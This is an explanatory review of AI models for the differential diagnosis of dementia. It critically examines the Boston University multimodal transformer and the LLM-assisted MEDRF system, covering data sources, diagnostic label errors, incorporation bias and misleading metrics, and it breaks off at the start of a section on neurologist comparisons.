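# Multimodal AI for diagnosing dementia and other neurological diseases: evidence and failure modes

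## How dementia is diagnosed and how a diagnostic model is scored

Dementia is a decline in memory, language, judgment or other mental abilities that is severe enough to take away a person's independence. Several brain diseases can cause it, and working out which one explains a patient's symptoms is called differential diagnosis. Doctors use several kinds of data, or modalities: the patient's history, tests of memory and reasoning, brain scans, and measurements of proteins in spinal fluid and blood. Researchers have recently trained deep learning systems (large neural networks fitted to many past cases) to combine these modalities and return a probability for each possible disease. Judging such a system requires some knowledge of the diseases, how the correct diagnosis is established, and what the reported scores mean.

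Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline, usually in memory, that falls between normal aging and dementia. People with MCI still manage daily life independently. Aisen, Donohue and colleagues report in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core* (2024) that 10% to 20% of people aged 70 and over have MCI. In most studies, 10% to 15% of people with MCI develop dementia each year.

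### The diseases behind dementia

*On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* (Wei, Masurkar and Razavian, 2023) estimates that Alzheimer's disease accounts for 60% to 80% of dementia cases. The disease's defining features under the microscope are plaques of the protein amyloid between nerve cells and tangles of the protein tau inside them. Memory loss is usually the first symptom.

In Lewy body dementia, the protein alpha-synuclein builds up inside nerve cells. Doctors look for four core features: visual hallucinations, alertness that rises and falls, acting out dreams during sleep, and parkinsonism, meaning slowness, stiffness or tremor. Dementia plus two of these features is enough for a diagnosis of "probable" dementia with Lewy bodies. If Parkinson's disease began at least a year before the dementia, the diagnosis is Parkinson's disease dementia, which is also a form of Lewy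 body dementia.

Vascular dementia results from damage to the brain's blood supply and often worsens in steps after strokes. Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes and changes personality, behavior or language before memory. Its early signs can resemble depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. In *Frontotemporal dementia*, Dattola, Ielo and colleagues (2025) attribute frequent missed diagnoses to that overlap.

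Many patients have more than one of these diseases, which is called mixed dementia. Among 1,920 Americans whose brains pathologists examined after death, Wei and colleagues counted 788 with Alzheimer's disease, 140 with Lewy body disease and 572 with both, so four in five of the people with Lewy body disease also had Alzheimer's. The proportions differ between populations. In *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil*, which covers 287 people with dementia, vascular disease alone (74 people) was slightly more common than Alzheimer's alone (71), and nearly a quarter had mixed dementia.

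The cause matters because treatments differ. Two antibody drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, clear amyloid from the brain and slow decline in early Alzheimer's disease, so they have no target in a patient without amyloid. Doctors need to be particularly cautious about prescribing antipsychotic drugs for hallucinations or agitation in patients with Lewy body disease. Treating these patients for the wrong disease can worsen both thinking and movement, according to the University of Florida's *As dementia cases rise, UF researchers develop a breakthrough AI tool* (2026). A correct diagnosis also lets families prepare for the movement problems and psychosis that Lewy body disease often causes.

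### What each modality shows

A work-up starts with the history, taken from the patient and from someone who knows the patient well. Sudden, stepwise decline suggests strokes, and a change in personality suggests frontotemporal disease. Cognitive testing comes next. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) gives a score out of 30 for overall cognition, and longer batteries test delayed recall, naming, attention and planning separately. The Clinical Dementia Rating grades how much the impairment affects daily life, from 0 (none) through 0.5 (very mild) to 3 (severe). These tests measure how severe the impairment is and which abilities it affects, but they don't identify the disease causing it.

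Structural MRI shows where the brain has shrunk. In Alzheimer's disease, shrinkage typically begins in the hippocampus and the neighboring entorhinal cortex, which support memory. In frontotemporal dementia, it centers on the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes. Diffusion MRI measures how water moves through tissue, which reveals damage to the nerve fibers connecting brain regions and, with some methods, extra fluid that often accompanies cell damage and inflammation. CT is faster and more widely available than MRI but shows soft tissue less clearly. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

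PET scans use radioactive tracers. In FDG-PET the tracer is a form of sugar, and the scan maps how much energy each brain region uses. The patterns overlap between diseases. *Multimodal neuroimaging and AI integration in cognitive disorders* (Dang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which 29% of patients with dementia with Lewy bodies and 35% of those with frontotemporal dementia had a pattern indistinguishable from Alzheimer's. Amyloid PET and tau PET use tracers that stick to those proteins. In a review that compared scans with autopsy, whose abstract appeared in Physician's Weekly, amyloid PET had a median sensitivity of 91% (the share of people with the disease whom a test picks up) and a specificity of 92% (the share of people without it whom the test clears). FDG-PET was almost as sensitive, at 89%, but its specificity was only 74%.

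The same proteins can be measured in spinal fluid, which a doctor draws through a needle in the lower back. Until recently, this procedure and PET were the only ways to show Alzheimer's changes in a living patient. Blood tests can now show them too. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first in May 2025 and had cleared four by September 2026, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). These tests are now a serious alternative to AI models that estimate amyloid from other data. No blood test for Lewy body or frontotemporal disease is as well established.

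### Who the data come from

Training a model requires data from many patients who had roughly the same tests, and two large datasets from research volunteers supply much of it.

The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools standardized records from Alzheimer's research centers across the United States. Participants make repeated visits, and some donate their brains. In *NACC data*, Chan, Xia and Kukull (2025) counted 51,984 people who joined at 42 centers between 2005 and 2024. They describe NACC as a volunteer sample that does not represent older Americans in general, and 58% of participants had a parent, sibling or child with cognitive impairment. Each center also recruits to suit its own research. Depending on the center, between 18% and 76% of participants had normal cognition at their first visit, and between 6% and 42% had no more than a high school education.

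The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) began in 2004 to help researchers design drug trials. Aisen and colleagues report 2,482 volunteers, 88% of them White, with an average of 16.1 years of education, roughly a college degree. *Tackling a Major Deficiency of Diversity in Alzheimer's Disease Therapeutic Trials* describes how ADNI's sites recruited through online advertisements, local radio and newspapers, and patient registries. The entry rules for the first phase narrowed the group further by requiring volunteers to be in good general health, those with MCI to have a memory problem specifically, and those with dementia to meet the criteria for probable Alzheimer's disease. ADNI never set out to recruit people with vascular, Lewy body or frontotemporal dementia. A model trained only on ADNI can therefore learn to tell Alzheimer's disease from healthy aging, but it has almost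 no examples for learning the harder task of telling Alzheimer's from other causes of dementia.

### Reference standards and their errors

Researchers score a model by comparing its answers with a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. Autopsy is the best standard available because a pathologist can look for every relevant protein in every region. But few people have an autopsy, and the disease can advance between a diagnosis in the clinic and death. In Wei and colleagues' data, an average of 6.3 years passed between the first visit at which a person's impairment was rated very mild and the autopsy.

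Biomarkers are measurable signs of disease, such as amyloid on a PET scan. They can be measured in living patients and agree well with autopsy for Alzheimer's disease. But amyloid can be present without causing symptoms, as it was in more than a third of ADNI's cognitively normal volunteers.

A clinician's diagnosis is the weakest standard and the easiest to get in large numbers. Several groups have checked it against autopsy. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases* (Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) compared hospital diagnoses with brain examinations in 455 German cases from 1993 to 2017. *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* (Goodheart, Brazier and colleagues, 2025) did the same for Lewy body dementia using 8,188 NACC autopsies. The table compares their results with those from Wei and colleagues and from Brazil.

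| Patients | Diagnosis in life | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 455 cases (Vöglein and colleagues) | Alzheimer's disease | 77% | 90% |
| | Lewy body dementia or Parkinson's disease | 77% | 93% |
| | Frontotemporal dementia | 53% | 95% |
| NACC, 8,188 cases (Goodheart and colleagues) | Lewy body dementia | 41% | 94% |
| NACC, 1,368 people at their first visit with mild dementia (Wei and colleagues) | Alzheimer's alone | 86% | 37% |
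| | Lewy body disease alone | 32% | 97% |
| | Both | 6% | 96% |
| Brazil, 287 people with dementia (*Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil*) | Alzheimer's disease | 83% | 47% |
| | Vascular dementia | 47% | 70% |
| | Lewy body or Parkinson's dementia | 18% | 97% |

Outside the German series, doctors overdiagnose Alzheimer's and miss many cases of other dementias. Of the 1,020 people in NACC with Lewy bodies throughout the cortex, clinicians recognized Lewy body dementia in 419 and diagnosed 483 with Alzheimer's and no Lewy body component. Women made up 46% of the missed cases but 23% of the recognized ones. These clinicians worked at specialist research centers, so ordinary clinics are unlikely to do better.

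Some of the spread in the table comes from how each group counted. The German figure for Lewy body disease looks good partly because it includes Parkinson's disease, whose movement symptoms are easier to recognize. Vöglein and colleagues also counted a diagnosis as correct if clinicians had reached it at any work-up. Wei and colleagues were stricter and counted a diagnosis of Alzheimer's alone as an error if the brain also contained Lewy bodies. Clinicians gave that diagnosis to 996 people at the mild dementia stage. Autopsy found Alzheimer's disease in 878 of them (88%), but 371 of the 878 also had Lewy body disease, so their diagnoses counted as errors.

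Checks against biomarkers give similar results. When ADNI added amyloid PET, about 25% of its volunteers with mild dementia and 45% of those with MCI had no amyloid, although experts had selected them. In the Swedish study *Blood Biomarkers to Detect Alzheimer Disease in Primary Care and Secondary Care* (2024), doctors judged patients from an examination, cognitive tests and a CT scan. PsychiatryOnline reported that dementia specialists were right about Alzheimer's 73% of the time and primary care doctors 61%, compared with 91% for a blood test. Half the patients had the disease, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

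A model trained on clinicians' labels learns to copy these errors, and a test against the same kind of label counts each copied error as a correct answer. Incorporation bias can also inflate the model's measured accuracy. If a clinician used a memory score to reach the diagnosis and the model receives the same score, some of their agreement comes from that shared information.

### Sensitivity, prevalence and the other scores

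A diagnostic model usually gives each patient a number between 0 and 1 for each disease, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the number counts as a positive result. Lowering the cut-off catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher number than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When a model covers many diseases, developers often report one combined figure, either a micro-average, which pools all the decisions, or a macro-average, which is the mean of the diseases' individual scores.

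None of these measures answers the question a doctor has after a positive result: how likely is it that this patient has the disease? The answer is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who really have it. It depends on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people tested:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

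A test's positive predictive value (PPV) depends on how common the disease is among the people tested, even if its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 people in a specialist clinic where half have the disease. It flags 450 of the 500 people with the disease and 50 of the 500 without it, so 450 of the 500 flagged patients have the disease, a PPV of 90%. If only 5% of the 1,000 people have the disease, the same test flags 45 of the 50 with it and 95 of the 950 without it. Only 45 of the 140 flagged patients then have the disease, a PPV of about 32%.

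Real tests show a similar drop. In *Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care*, a study of 1,767 people with cognitive symptoms, a blood test had a PPV of 89% to 95% in specialist clinics and 82% in primary care. Prevalence may not be the only reason, since overall accuracy was also lower in primary care. In the German autopsy series, clinicians identified all ten patients whose main disease was motor neuron disease, with a specificity of 98%, but their PPV was only 50% because ten of their 20 diagnoses were counted as wrong. That figure needs care, because eight of those ten patients did have motor neuron disease, alongside a frontotemporal disease that the pathologists judged to be the main one.

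AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is a summary score that reflects this effect. The curve plots PPV (which computer scientists call precision) against sensitivity (recall) as the cut-off moves. A model that guesses at random has an AUPR about equal to the prevalence, so about 0.05 for a disease that affects 5% of the patients tested. An AUPR of 0.4 would be respectable there but worse than guessing if half the patients had the disease. AUPR values from two groups of patients are comparable only if the disease is about equally common in both.

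Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often patients actually have the disease. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of Alzheimer's disease, about 70% turn out to have it. A model can rank patients very well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would make them too low without changing the order of the patients or the AUROC. A model trained where Alzheimer's is common will tend to give probabilities that are too high where it is rare, unless someone recalibrates it.

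These scores also depend on which patients the developers test. In an internal test, they hold back some patients from the same source as the training data. In an external test, they use patients from institutions or studies that supplied no training data, with different scanners, referral habits and mixtures of disease. Omarov (2026), in *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, warns that MRI models with apparently strong results can perform worse on clinical patients who differ from a curated training group. An external test is stronger evidence when the new patients differ more from the training patients. ADNI provides new records for testing a model trained on NACC, but both groups consist largely of White, well-educated people who volunteered for Alzheimer's research.

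## The Boston University model: ten causes of dementia from mixed clinical data

ADNI includes almost no patients whose dementia has a cause other than Alzheimer's disease, so a group at Boston University combined it with eight other datasets. *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik et al., 2024) describes a model that accepts whatever a clinic has recorded about a patient, from age and medication to memory scores and MRI scans. It returns thirteen scores: three for normal cognition, MCI and dementia, and ten for possible causes of dementia.

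### The patients and the ten categories

The combined data cover 51,269 people, of whom 19,849 had normal cognition, 9,357 had MCI and 22,063 had dementia. NACC supplied 88% of them. The rest came from ADNI, six smaller cohorts and the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Several of the smaller cohorts recruited people with frontotemporal dementia, Lewy body dementia or Parkinson's disease.

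Neurologists on the team sorted the diagnoses by who would look after the patient. Dementia with Lewy bodies and Parkinson's disease dementia share a category, for example, because movement disorder specialists usually treat both. A patient can belong to several categories, so the 22,063 people with dementia have 29,716 cause labels between them.

| Category | What it includes | People |
|---|---|---|
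| Alzheimer's disease | | 17,346 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | Also progressive supranuclear palsy and corticobasal degeneration, two related movement diseases | 3,076 |
| Psychiatric conditions | Depression, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder | 2,700 |
| Vascular dementia | Also strokes and other vascular brain injury | 2,032 |
| Lewy body dementia | Also Parkinson's disease dementia | 2,003 |
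| Other conditions | Tumors, Huntington's disease, Down syndrome, seizures | 1,234 |
| Systemic and environmental factors | Infections, alcohol, medications, metabolic disorders | 808 |
| Traumatic brain injury | | 265 |
| Normal pressure hydrocephalus | Excess fluid in the brain's inner chambers | 138 |
| Prion disease | Mainly Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease | 114 |

Every patient in six of these categories (psychiatric conditions, other conditions, systemic factors, brain injury, hydrocephalus and prion disease) came from NACC, so the study could not test the model on them in any other cohort.

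Many NACC participants had several visits on file. Xue and colleagues gave priority to visits at which the person had dementia, then chose the one with the most data. This made good use of the dataset, but it meant the model was trained and tested on fuller records than a doctor has when a patient first comes in.

### From a patient's record to thirteen scores

The core of the model is a transformer, a type of neural network that takes in a set of vectors (lists of numbers) and uses each one to adjust how it processes the others. The model first converts each item in the patient's record into a vector of 256 numbers. The 391 non-imaging features cover demographics, medical and family history, laboratory results, medication, cognitive tests and daily functioning. For a numerical feature such as age, the model multiplies the value by a set of learned weights. For a categorical feature such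 as sex, it looks up the learned vector for the patient's answer.

An MRI scan contains millions of values, so it needs more processing. Software removes the skull from the image, aligns the brain with a standard template and scales the brightness to between 0 and 1. The scan then goes through Swin UNETR, a 3D medical imaging network pretrained on scans of the chest, abdomen, head and neck. Swin UNETR divides the volume into small cubes and condenses it to about 49,000 numbers, which a smaller trainable module compresses to 256. The whole scan therefore enters the transformer as one vector, like the patient's age.

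The study used 8,155 MRI volumes for 51,269 people, so at least 84% had no MRI and the model is based mostly on clinical records. Xue and colleagues also excluded diffusion scans because these came as two-dimensional slices. This is a significant limitation for prion disease, which radiologists look for mainly on diffusion scans.

The transformer feeds thirteen separate yes-or-no outputs, so the scores don't have to add up to 100%, and a patient can score highly for both Alzheimer's and vascular dementia.

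**Random feature masking** prepares the model for incomplete records. Each time a patient comes up in training, the software picks a random number, keeps that many of the patient's available features at random, and hides the rest. If a patient has 200 recorded features and the number is 30, the model predicts from 30. Over training, the model therefore trains on nearly empty records as often as on nearly full ones. Training on every combination would be impossible, since 391 features have more than 10^117 possible subsets.

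Labels can also be missing, because a cohort recruited to study one disease may have no record of whether its volunteers also had the other nine. Xue and colleagues kept these patients and calculated the training error only for outputs that had labels, so a patient with only one known label still helps to train that output.

The training error, or loss, has two main parts. The larger is focal loss, which gives more weight to cases the model gets wrong. For a patient who has the disease, the standard loss is 22 times as large at a score of 0.1 as at 0.9. Focal loss multiplies the standard loss by the square of the gap between the score and the correct answer, which raises that ratio to nearly 1,800. It also gives extra weight to patients who have a rare disease. Under the formula, an error on a patient with prion disease counts roughly 200 times as much as the same error on someone without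 it.

The other part is ranking loss, which compares the scores within one patient. Each category the patient has should score at least 0.25 higher than each category the patient doesn't have. If Alzheimer's is the correct answer and scores 0.6 while Lewy body dementia scores 0.5, the gap is 0.15 too small, so the penalty is 0.15. Ranking loss has a very small weight in the total.

The extra weight for rare diseases helps the model detect them, but it also pushes their scores well above the true chance of disease. Xue and colleagues call the outputs probabilities, yet a prion score of 0.3 shouldn't be taken to mean a 30% chance of prion disease. They don't list calibration among their performance measures. Until someone checks calibration, the scores are better for ranking patients than for telling a family how likely a diagnosis is.

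### Why the micro-average flatters

The table shows the main results. The figures for cognitive state come from NACC patients held out from training and from ADNI and Framingham. The figures for the ten causes come only from the held-out NACC patients.

| Task | Type of average | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, MCI or dementia | Micro | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| | Macro | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Ten causes of dementia | Micro | 0.96 | 0.70 |
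| | Macro | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The two averages are nearly equal for cognitive state because all three groups are large. They differ for the ten causes, for which the abstract reports the micro-averaged AUROC of 0.96.

A micro-average can mislead. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients have disease A and 2 have disease B. An empty model, which ignores patient data, gives every patient a score of 0.80 for A and 0.02 for B. It cannot tell patients apart, so its AUROC is 0.5 for each disease, and its macro-average is also 0.5.

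The micro-average pools all 200 decisions. The disease is present in 82 of them and absent in 118, giving 82 × 118 = 9,676 pairs of one "present" and one "absent" decision. The empty model gives the "present" decision the higher score in 80 × 98 = 7,840 pairs, because A is common and B is rare. Another 1,796 pairs are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (7,840 + 898) ÷ 9,676, or about 0.90. The micro-averaged AUPR is also high, about 0.79, while the macro-averaged AUPR is 0.41.

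In the NACC data, 16,131 people had Alzheimer's disease and 114 had prion disease, with the other eight causes in between. By the same calculation, a model that gave every patient these base rates would have a micro-averaged AUROC of about 0.87 among people with dementia, or 0.84 if the test also included people without it. The 0.96 should be compared with this baseline, not with 0.5.

The macro-averages are a fairer guide, and they show that the model does better than guessing. Its macro-averaged AUROC is 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and its macro-averaged AUPR is 0.36. Guessing would give an AUPR between 0.06 and 0.14, depending on whether people without dementia are included.

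An AUPR of 0.36 still means many false alarms for the rarer diseases. Normal pressure hydrocephalus affects about one in 150 of the NACC participants with dementia. Even if a test had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 6% of the patients it flagged in this group would have the condition. Hydrocephalus is one of the few causes on the list that surgeons can treat, so a flag could lead to further procedures.

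Xue and colleagues also report consistent performance across age, sex and race, with a micro-averaged AUROC above 0.94 for the causes of dementia in every subgroup. These figures have the same weakness, because a high micro-average can hide poor results on a subgroup's rarer diseases.

### Patients with two causes

The team also tested the model on combinations of causes that had at least 25 patients in the held-out NACC data. For pairs, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78, and the AUPR ranged from 0.08 to 0.60. The model did best on Lewy body dementia with a psychiatric condition. For the combination of Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia and a psychiatric condition, the AUROC was 0.73.

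The labels for combined Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease are the least trustworthy in the study. Wei and colleagues' autopsy comparison showed that clinicians at NACC centers rarely recognize this combination in mild dementia. The test counted a patient as mixed only if a clinician had already diagnosed both diseases, so it cannot support Xue and colleagues' claim that their model's performance on this pair shows it can detect mixed dementias that doctors commonly recognize only after death. Mixed cases that the clinicians missed counted as single-disease cases, and correctly finding the second disease in them would have lowered the model's score.

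### What happened outside NACC

The 0.94 for cognitive state is partly an internal result, since about 8,900 of the roughly 12,900 people tested came from NACC. The scores for ADNI and Framingham alone are more informative.

ADNI records lacked about 69% of the data that NACC had, but the model still reached an average AUROC of 0.91, weighted by group size. This is good evidence that feature masking works. However, ADNI is a fairly easy test because its groups were more clearly separated than patients in a clinic would be. Nearly all its volunteers with normal cognition had a Clinical Dementia Rating of 0, and nearly all those with MCI had 0.5.

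On the Framingham data, which had 94% fewer features than NACC's, the model's AUROC fell to 0.68 and its AUPR to 0.53. Its dementia scores did not differ significantly between people with normal cognition and people with mild impairment, which is the distinction a screening tool most needs to make. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the small number of features, the community-based cohort and how Framingham's expert panel makes diagnoses. All three changed at once, so the result can't show how much each contributed. The systematic review *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis* (2026) also found that reported accuracy is often high in curated or internally tested groups and more modest in population-based and external tests.

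The team compared its transformer with CatBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The two performed about equally well on NACC, but the transformer's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.21 higher on ADNI and Framingham, so its advantage is in handling unfamiliar data. The comparison covered only cognitive state, so it doesn't show whether a simpler method would do as well on the ten causes.

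Neither external test, on ADNI or Framingham, measured how well the model identifies the ten causes. ADNI could not have, because all its dementia patients were diagnosed with Alzheimer's. Framingham had 113 people with vascular dementia, 73 with Lewy body dementia and 8 with frontotemporal dementia, but the ten-cause scores don't include them. The evidence for the title's claim of differential diagnosis therefore comes from patients at the same research centers that supplied most of the training data.

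The team's claims became more cautious between the preprint and the journal version. Xue and colleagues ended the abstract of their March 2024 preprint with "promising implications for person-level management". The journal version replaced that phrase with a call for prospective studies, which enroll new patients and follow them forward.

### Early disease

The new Alzheimer's drugs are for people in the early stages, so a useful model should detect the disease in people with MCI. Xue and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's Alzheimer's scores for people whose impairment clinicians attributed to Alzheimer's disease with its scores for people whose impairment they attributed to something else.

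They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the shares of the two groups that score above it. A value of 0 means the two groups' scores are distributed identically, and 1 means a cut-off separates the groups perfectly.

Among 4,085 people with dementia, the KS statistic was 0.57, so a cut-off that caught 80% of the Alzheimer's patients would wrongly flag at least 23% of the others. Among 1,486 people with MCI, it was only 0.09, which is close to chance. A cut-off that caught 55% of those with Alzheimer's would also flag at least 46% of those without it.

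The MCI result was still statistically significant (P = 0.004), and Xue and colleagues take it as support for using the model in early detection. But with nearly 1,500 people, even a tiny difference between groups can be significant, so the P value is only evidence that the difference isn't zero.

The study gives no good evidence that the model can find the cause of MCI, though the model might do better than this figure suggests. The team trained the model's cause outputs mainly to recognize dementia, so MCI was a largely new task. The labels are also less reliable at the MCI stage, as ADNI's amyloid scans showed, and errors in the NACC labels would blur the difference between the two groups.

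### Labels made from the same information

Nearly all these scores measure agreement with clinicians' diagnoses. The clinicians based those diagnoses on much the same interviews and tests that the model receives, so incorporation bias can inflate the scores.

The first preprint, from February 2024, shows how direct the overlap can be. Xue and colleagues used Shapley analysis, a method that estimates how much each input moved the model's output, to list the most influential features for each disease. The model in the preprint was an earlier version with slightly lower scores, so the exact ranking may have changed. Some of the influential features were:

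- **For Alzheimer's disease:** whether the patient was taking a drug approved for Alzheimer's symptoms.
- **For Lewy body dementia:** whether the patient already had a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease.
- **For vascular dementia:** the impact of cerebrovascular disease on the patient's cognitive impairment.
- **For several diseases:** the patient's "cognitive status based on neuropsychological exam".

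A patient usually takes an Alzheimer's drug because a doctor has already diagnosed Alzheimer's. The vascular item is almost the diagnosis itself, since someone has to judge that blood vessel disease is harming the patient's thinking before filling it in. The last item is an overall judgment of the test results, and it also ranks among the key features for normal cognition in the journal version.

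Doctors also use existing diagnoses and prescriptions, so it is reasonable for the model to use them, and a tool that combines them sensibly could help a specialist with a complicated file. But a family doctor seeing a patient with new memory problems has no Alzheimer's prescription to enter and no specialist's summary of the cognitive tests. The model is likely to be less accurate for that patient, and the published scores can't show by how much. Researchers could estimate the difference by removing every input that records an earlier clinical judgment and testing the model again.

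Incorporation bias also affects the finding that the model's dementia score rose with the Clinical Dementia Rating. The rating was not an input, but the model did receive a questionnaire about daily activities that overlaps with much of it, so some agreement was almost guaranteed. Xue and colleagues also compared the model with neurologists, and they scored both against the same clinical labels.

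### Checks against scans and autopsies

Biomarkers and autopsies can avoid this problem, because amyloid on a PET scan doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion of the patient. Omarov argues that the field increasingly needs endpoints of this kind. Xue and colleagues checked their model against several of them. Its Alzheimer's scores were higher in people with positive amyloid, tau or FDG-PET scans, in both NACC and ADNI. Its Lewy body scores were higher in people with an abnormal DaTscan, which images the brain's dopamine system. All the differences were highly statistically significant.

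A significant difference between groups means that the average patient with amyloid scores higher than the average patient without it, but it doesn't measure how much the groups overlap, which determines how often the model is wrong about a single patient. The Mann-Whitney test, which the team used for most of these comparisons, measures this overlap by counting the pairs of one positive and one negative patient that the model ranks in the wrong order. For amyloid in NACC, that count was about 10,300. The 440 people in the comparison could form at most 220 × 220 = 48,400 such pairs, so the model ranked at least 21% of the pairs wrongly, and its AUROC for amyloid was at most 0.79.

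The same calculation gives these upper limits for the other checks:

| What the scan showed | Cohort | People | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloid | NACC | 440 | 0.79 |
| Tau | NACC | 132 | 0.79 |
| Tau | ADNI | 475 | 0.90 |
| Alzheimer's pattern on FDG-PET | NACC | 261 | 0.78 |
| Alzheimer's pattern on FDG-PET | ADNI | 760 | 0.90 |
| Abnormal DaTscan (Lewy body dementia) | NACC | 91 | 0.85 |

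The limits are moderately good. They show that the model learned something about the diseases and not only doctors' habits, but they leave much more uncertainty than a P value such as 10^-25 seems to suggest.

Some of the apparent errors may not be errors, since a low score for Alzheimer's dementia is correct for someone who has amyloid but no symptoms. Other checks may overstate the model's performance. In NACC, positivity came from yes-or-no entries on the centers' forms, and the clinicians who made the diagnoses may have known the scan results.

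The autopsy check included people who had a diagnosis from around three years before death. Alzheimer's scores were higher in those whose brains contained plaques and tangles. Vascular scores were higher in those with hardened small arteries or tiny old strokes, and frontotemporal scores were higher in those with deposits of TDP-43, a protein that builds up in many cases of frontotemporal dementia. But Alzheimer's scores were also higher in people with hardened small arteries, so a doctor choosing between Alzheimer's and vascular dementia can't use a raised Alzheimer's score to rule out vascular damage.

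The autopsy comparisons also leave out Lewy body disease, the diagnosis that clinicians in NACC miss most often. The only biological check on the model's Lewy body predictions is the DaTscan comparison in 91 people. A more useful analysis would take patients whose doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's disease but whose autopsies found Lewy bodies, and count how often the model had raised the possibility of Lewy body disease. If the model usually agreed with the doctors, it would do little to reduce these missed diagnoses.

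### MEDRF: adding a language model

Two years later, *A multimodal evidence-driven framework for clinical decision support in cognitive impairment* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presented MEDRF, a system that addresses some of the same problems. It consists of a classifier that works in stages and a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.

The classifier takes clinical data and MRI scans and first sorts people into normal cognition, MCI or dementia. It passes the probabilities to two further networks. One sorts MCI into five types by which mental abilities are impaired, and the other sorts dementia into seven causes. This follows the order in which doctors usually work, but a mistake in the first step can carry over into the next.

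The language model is meant to catch such mistakes. It receives a written summary of the patient, the classifier's probabilities and an automatically generated report on the MRI. Software also finds the 20 most similar patients among the 12,980 in the training data, along with relevant passages from a library of about 54,000 articles. The language model uses all this to confirm or change the diagnosis, then writes a report that explains its reasoning and cites its sources.

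Hu and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,840 people from NACC and 2,140 from OASIS-3, a collection of brain scans and clinical records from Washington University. In internal tests, the staged classifier got every label right for 65.9% of people, against 58.8% for a similar network without stages. Answering "normal" every time would have scored 62%, because that share of people had normal cognition. For the causes of dementia, the classifier got 89.9% of individual yes-or-no labels right, while answering "Alzheimer's and nothing else" for every person with dementia would score about 89%. This comparison is a little harsh, because the team set its cut-offs to find rare conditions, which lowers accuracy on common ones. Even so, these scores are little help in judging whether the system can tell the causes apart.

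The external test used 706 people from ADNI, whose records lacked between 83% and 93% of the features. The classifier alone was right about cognitive state in 70.6% of cases, and the language model alone was right in 65.5%. Combining them raised accuracy to 75.3%, or about 33 more people than the classifier alone. The largest gain was for MCI, where the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.29 to 0.47. The language model was Claude Sonnet 4, the best of three 2025 models the team tried, and a current model might produce a larger gain.

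Missing data is a plausible main reason for the drop to 0.68 in Framingham. Hu and colleagues tested MEDRF's classifier, a different model from Boston's, on held-out patients from NACC and OASIS-3 while hiding more and more of their clinical data. With about 95% of it missing, the classifier called most people normal, and its F1 score for cognitive state was 0.32, compared with 0.77 when they hid much less. The patients were the same, so missing data alone was enough to lower the score that much.

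The language model recovered much of the loss for cognitive state, bringing the F1 score back up to 0.61. It hardly improved the score for the causes of dementia, which rose from 0.05 to 0.06. When nearly all the data are missing, similar cases and medical articles can help a system detect impairment, but they can't replace the evidence needed to identify its cause.

Five clinicians rated each of 80 reports, giving an average score of 4.2 out of 5, and agreed with the report's diagnosis in 339 of the 400 ratings. However, 15 of the reports, which received 75 of the ratings, had the wrong diagnosis. Clinicians disagreed in only 61 ratings, so they agreed with a wrong diagnosis in at least 14. They were judging from the content of the report, and a well-argued report can make a wrong diagnosis convincing.

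MEDRF partly fixes one of the Boston model's weaknesses, because it copes better with very incomplete records when judging whether someone is impaired. The ADNI test again covered only normal cognition, MCI and dementia, so it doesn't provide the missing external test of the causes. MEDRF doesn't identify the cause of MCI either, since its five MCI types describe which abilities are impaired. Those types are also defined using the kind of cognitive tests that the classifier receives as input, which is a direct form of incorporation bias.

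The language model could even reinforce errors in the labels, because the 20 similar patients it uses were diagnosed by the same kind of clinicians who made the training labels. If those clinicians mistook Lewy body disease for Alzheimer's in several of the 20, the language model would receive the misdiagnoses as evidence that the new patient has Alzheimer's too.

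## Neurologists with and without the model: what the 26% gain measures

A doctor would use a system like the Boston University model as a second opinion, so it matters whether doctors diagnose better with it than without it. In the project's most quoted result, Xue and colleagues report that augmenting neurologists' assessments of 100 cases with their model raised the AUROC by 26.25%. No neurologist in this comparison used the model. The team averaged the neurologists' scores with the model's and measured how much better the averages ranked the patients.

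### How the comparison worked

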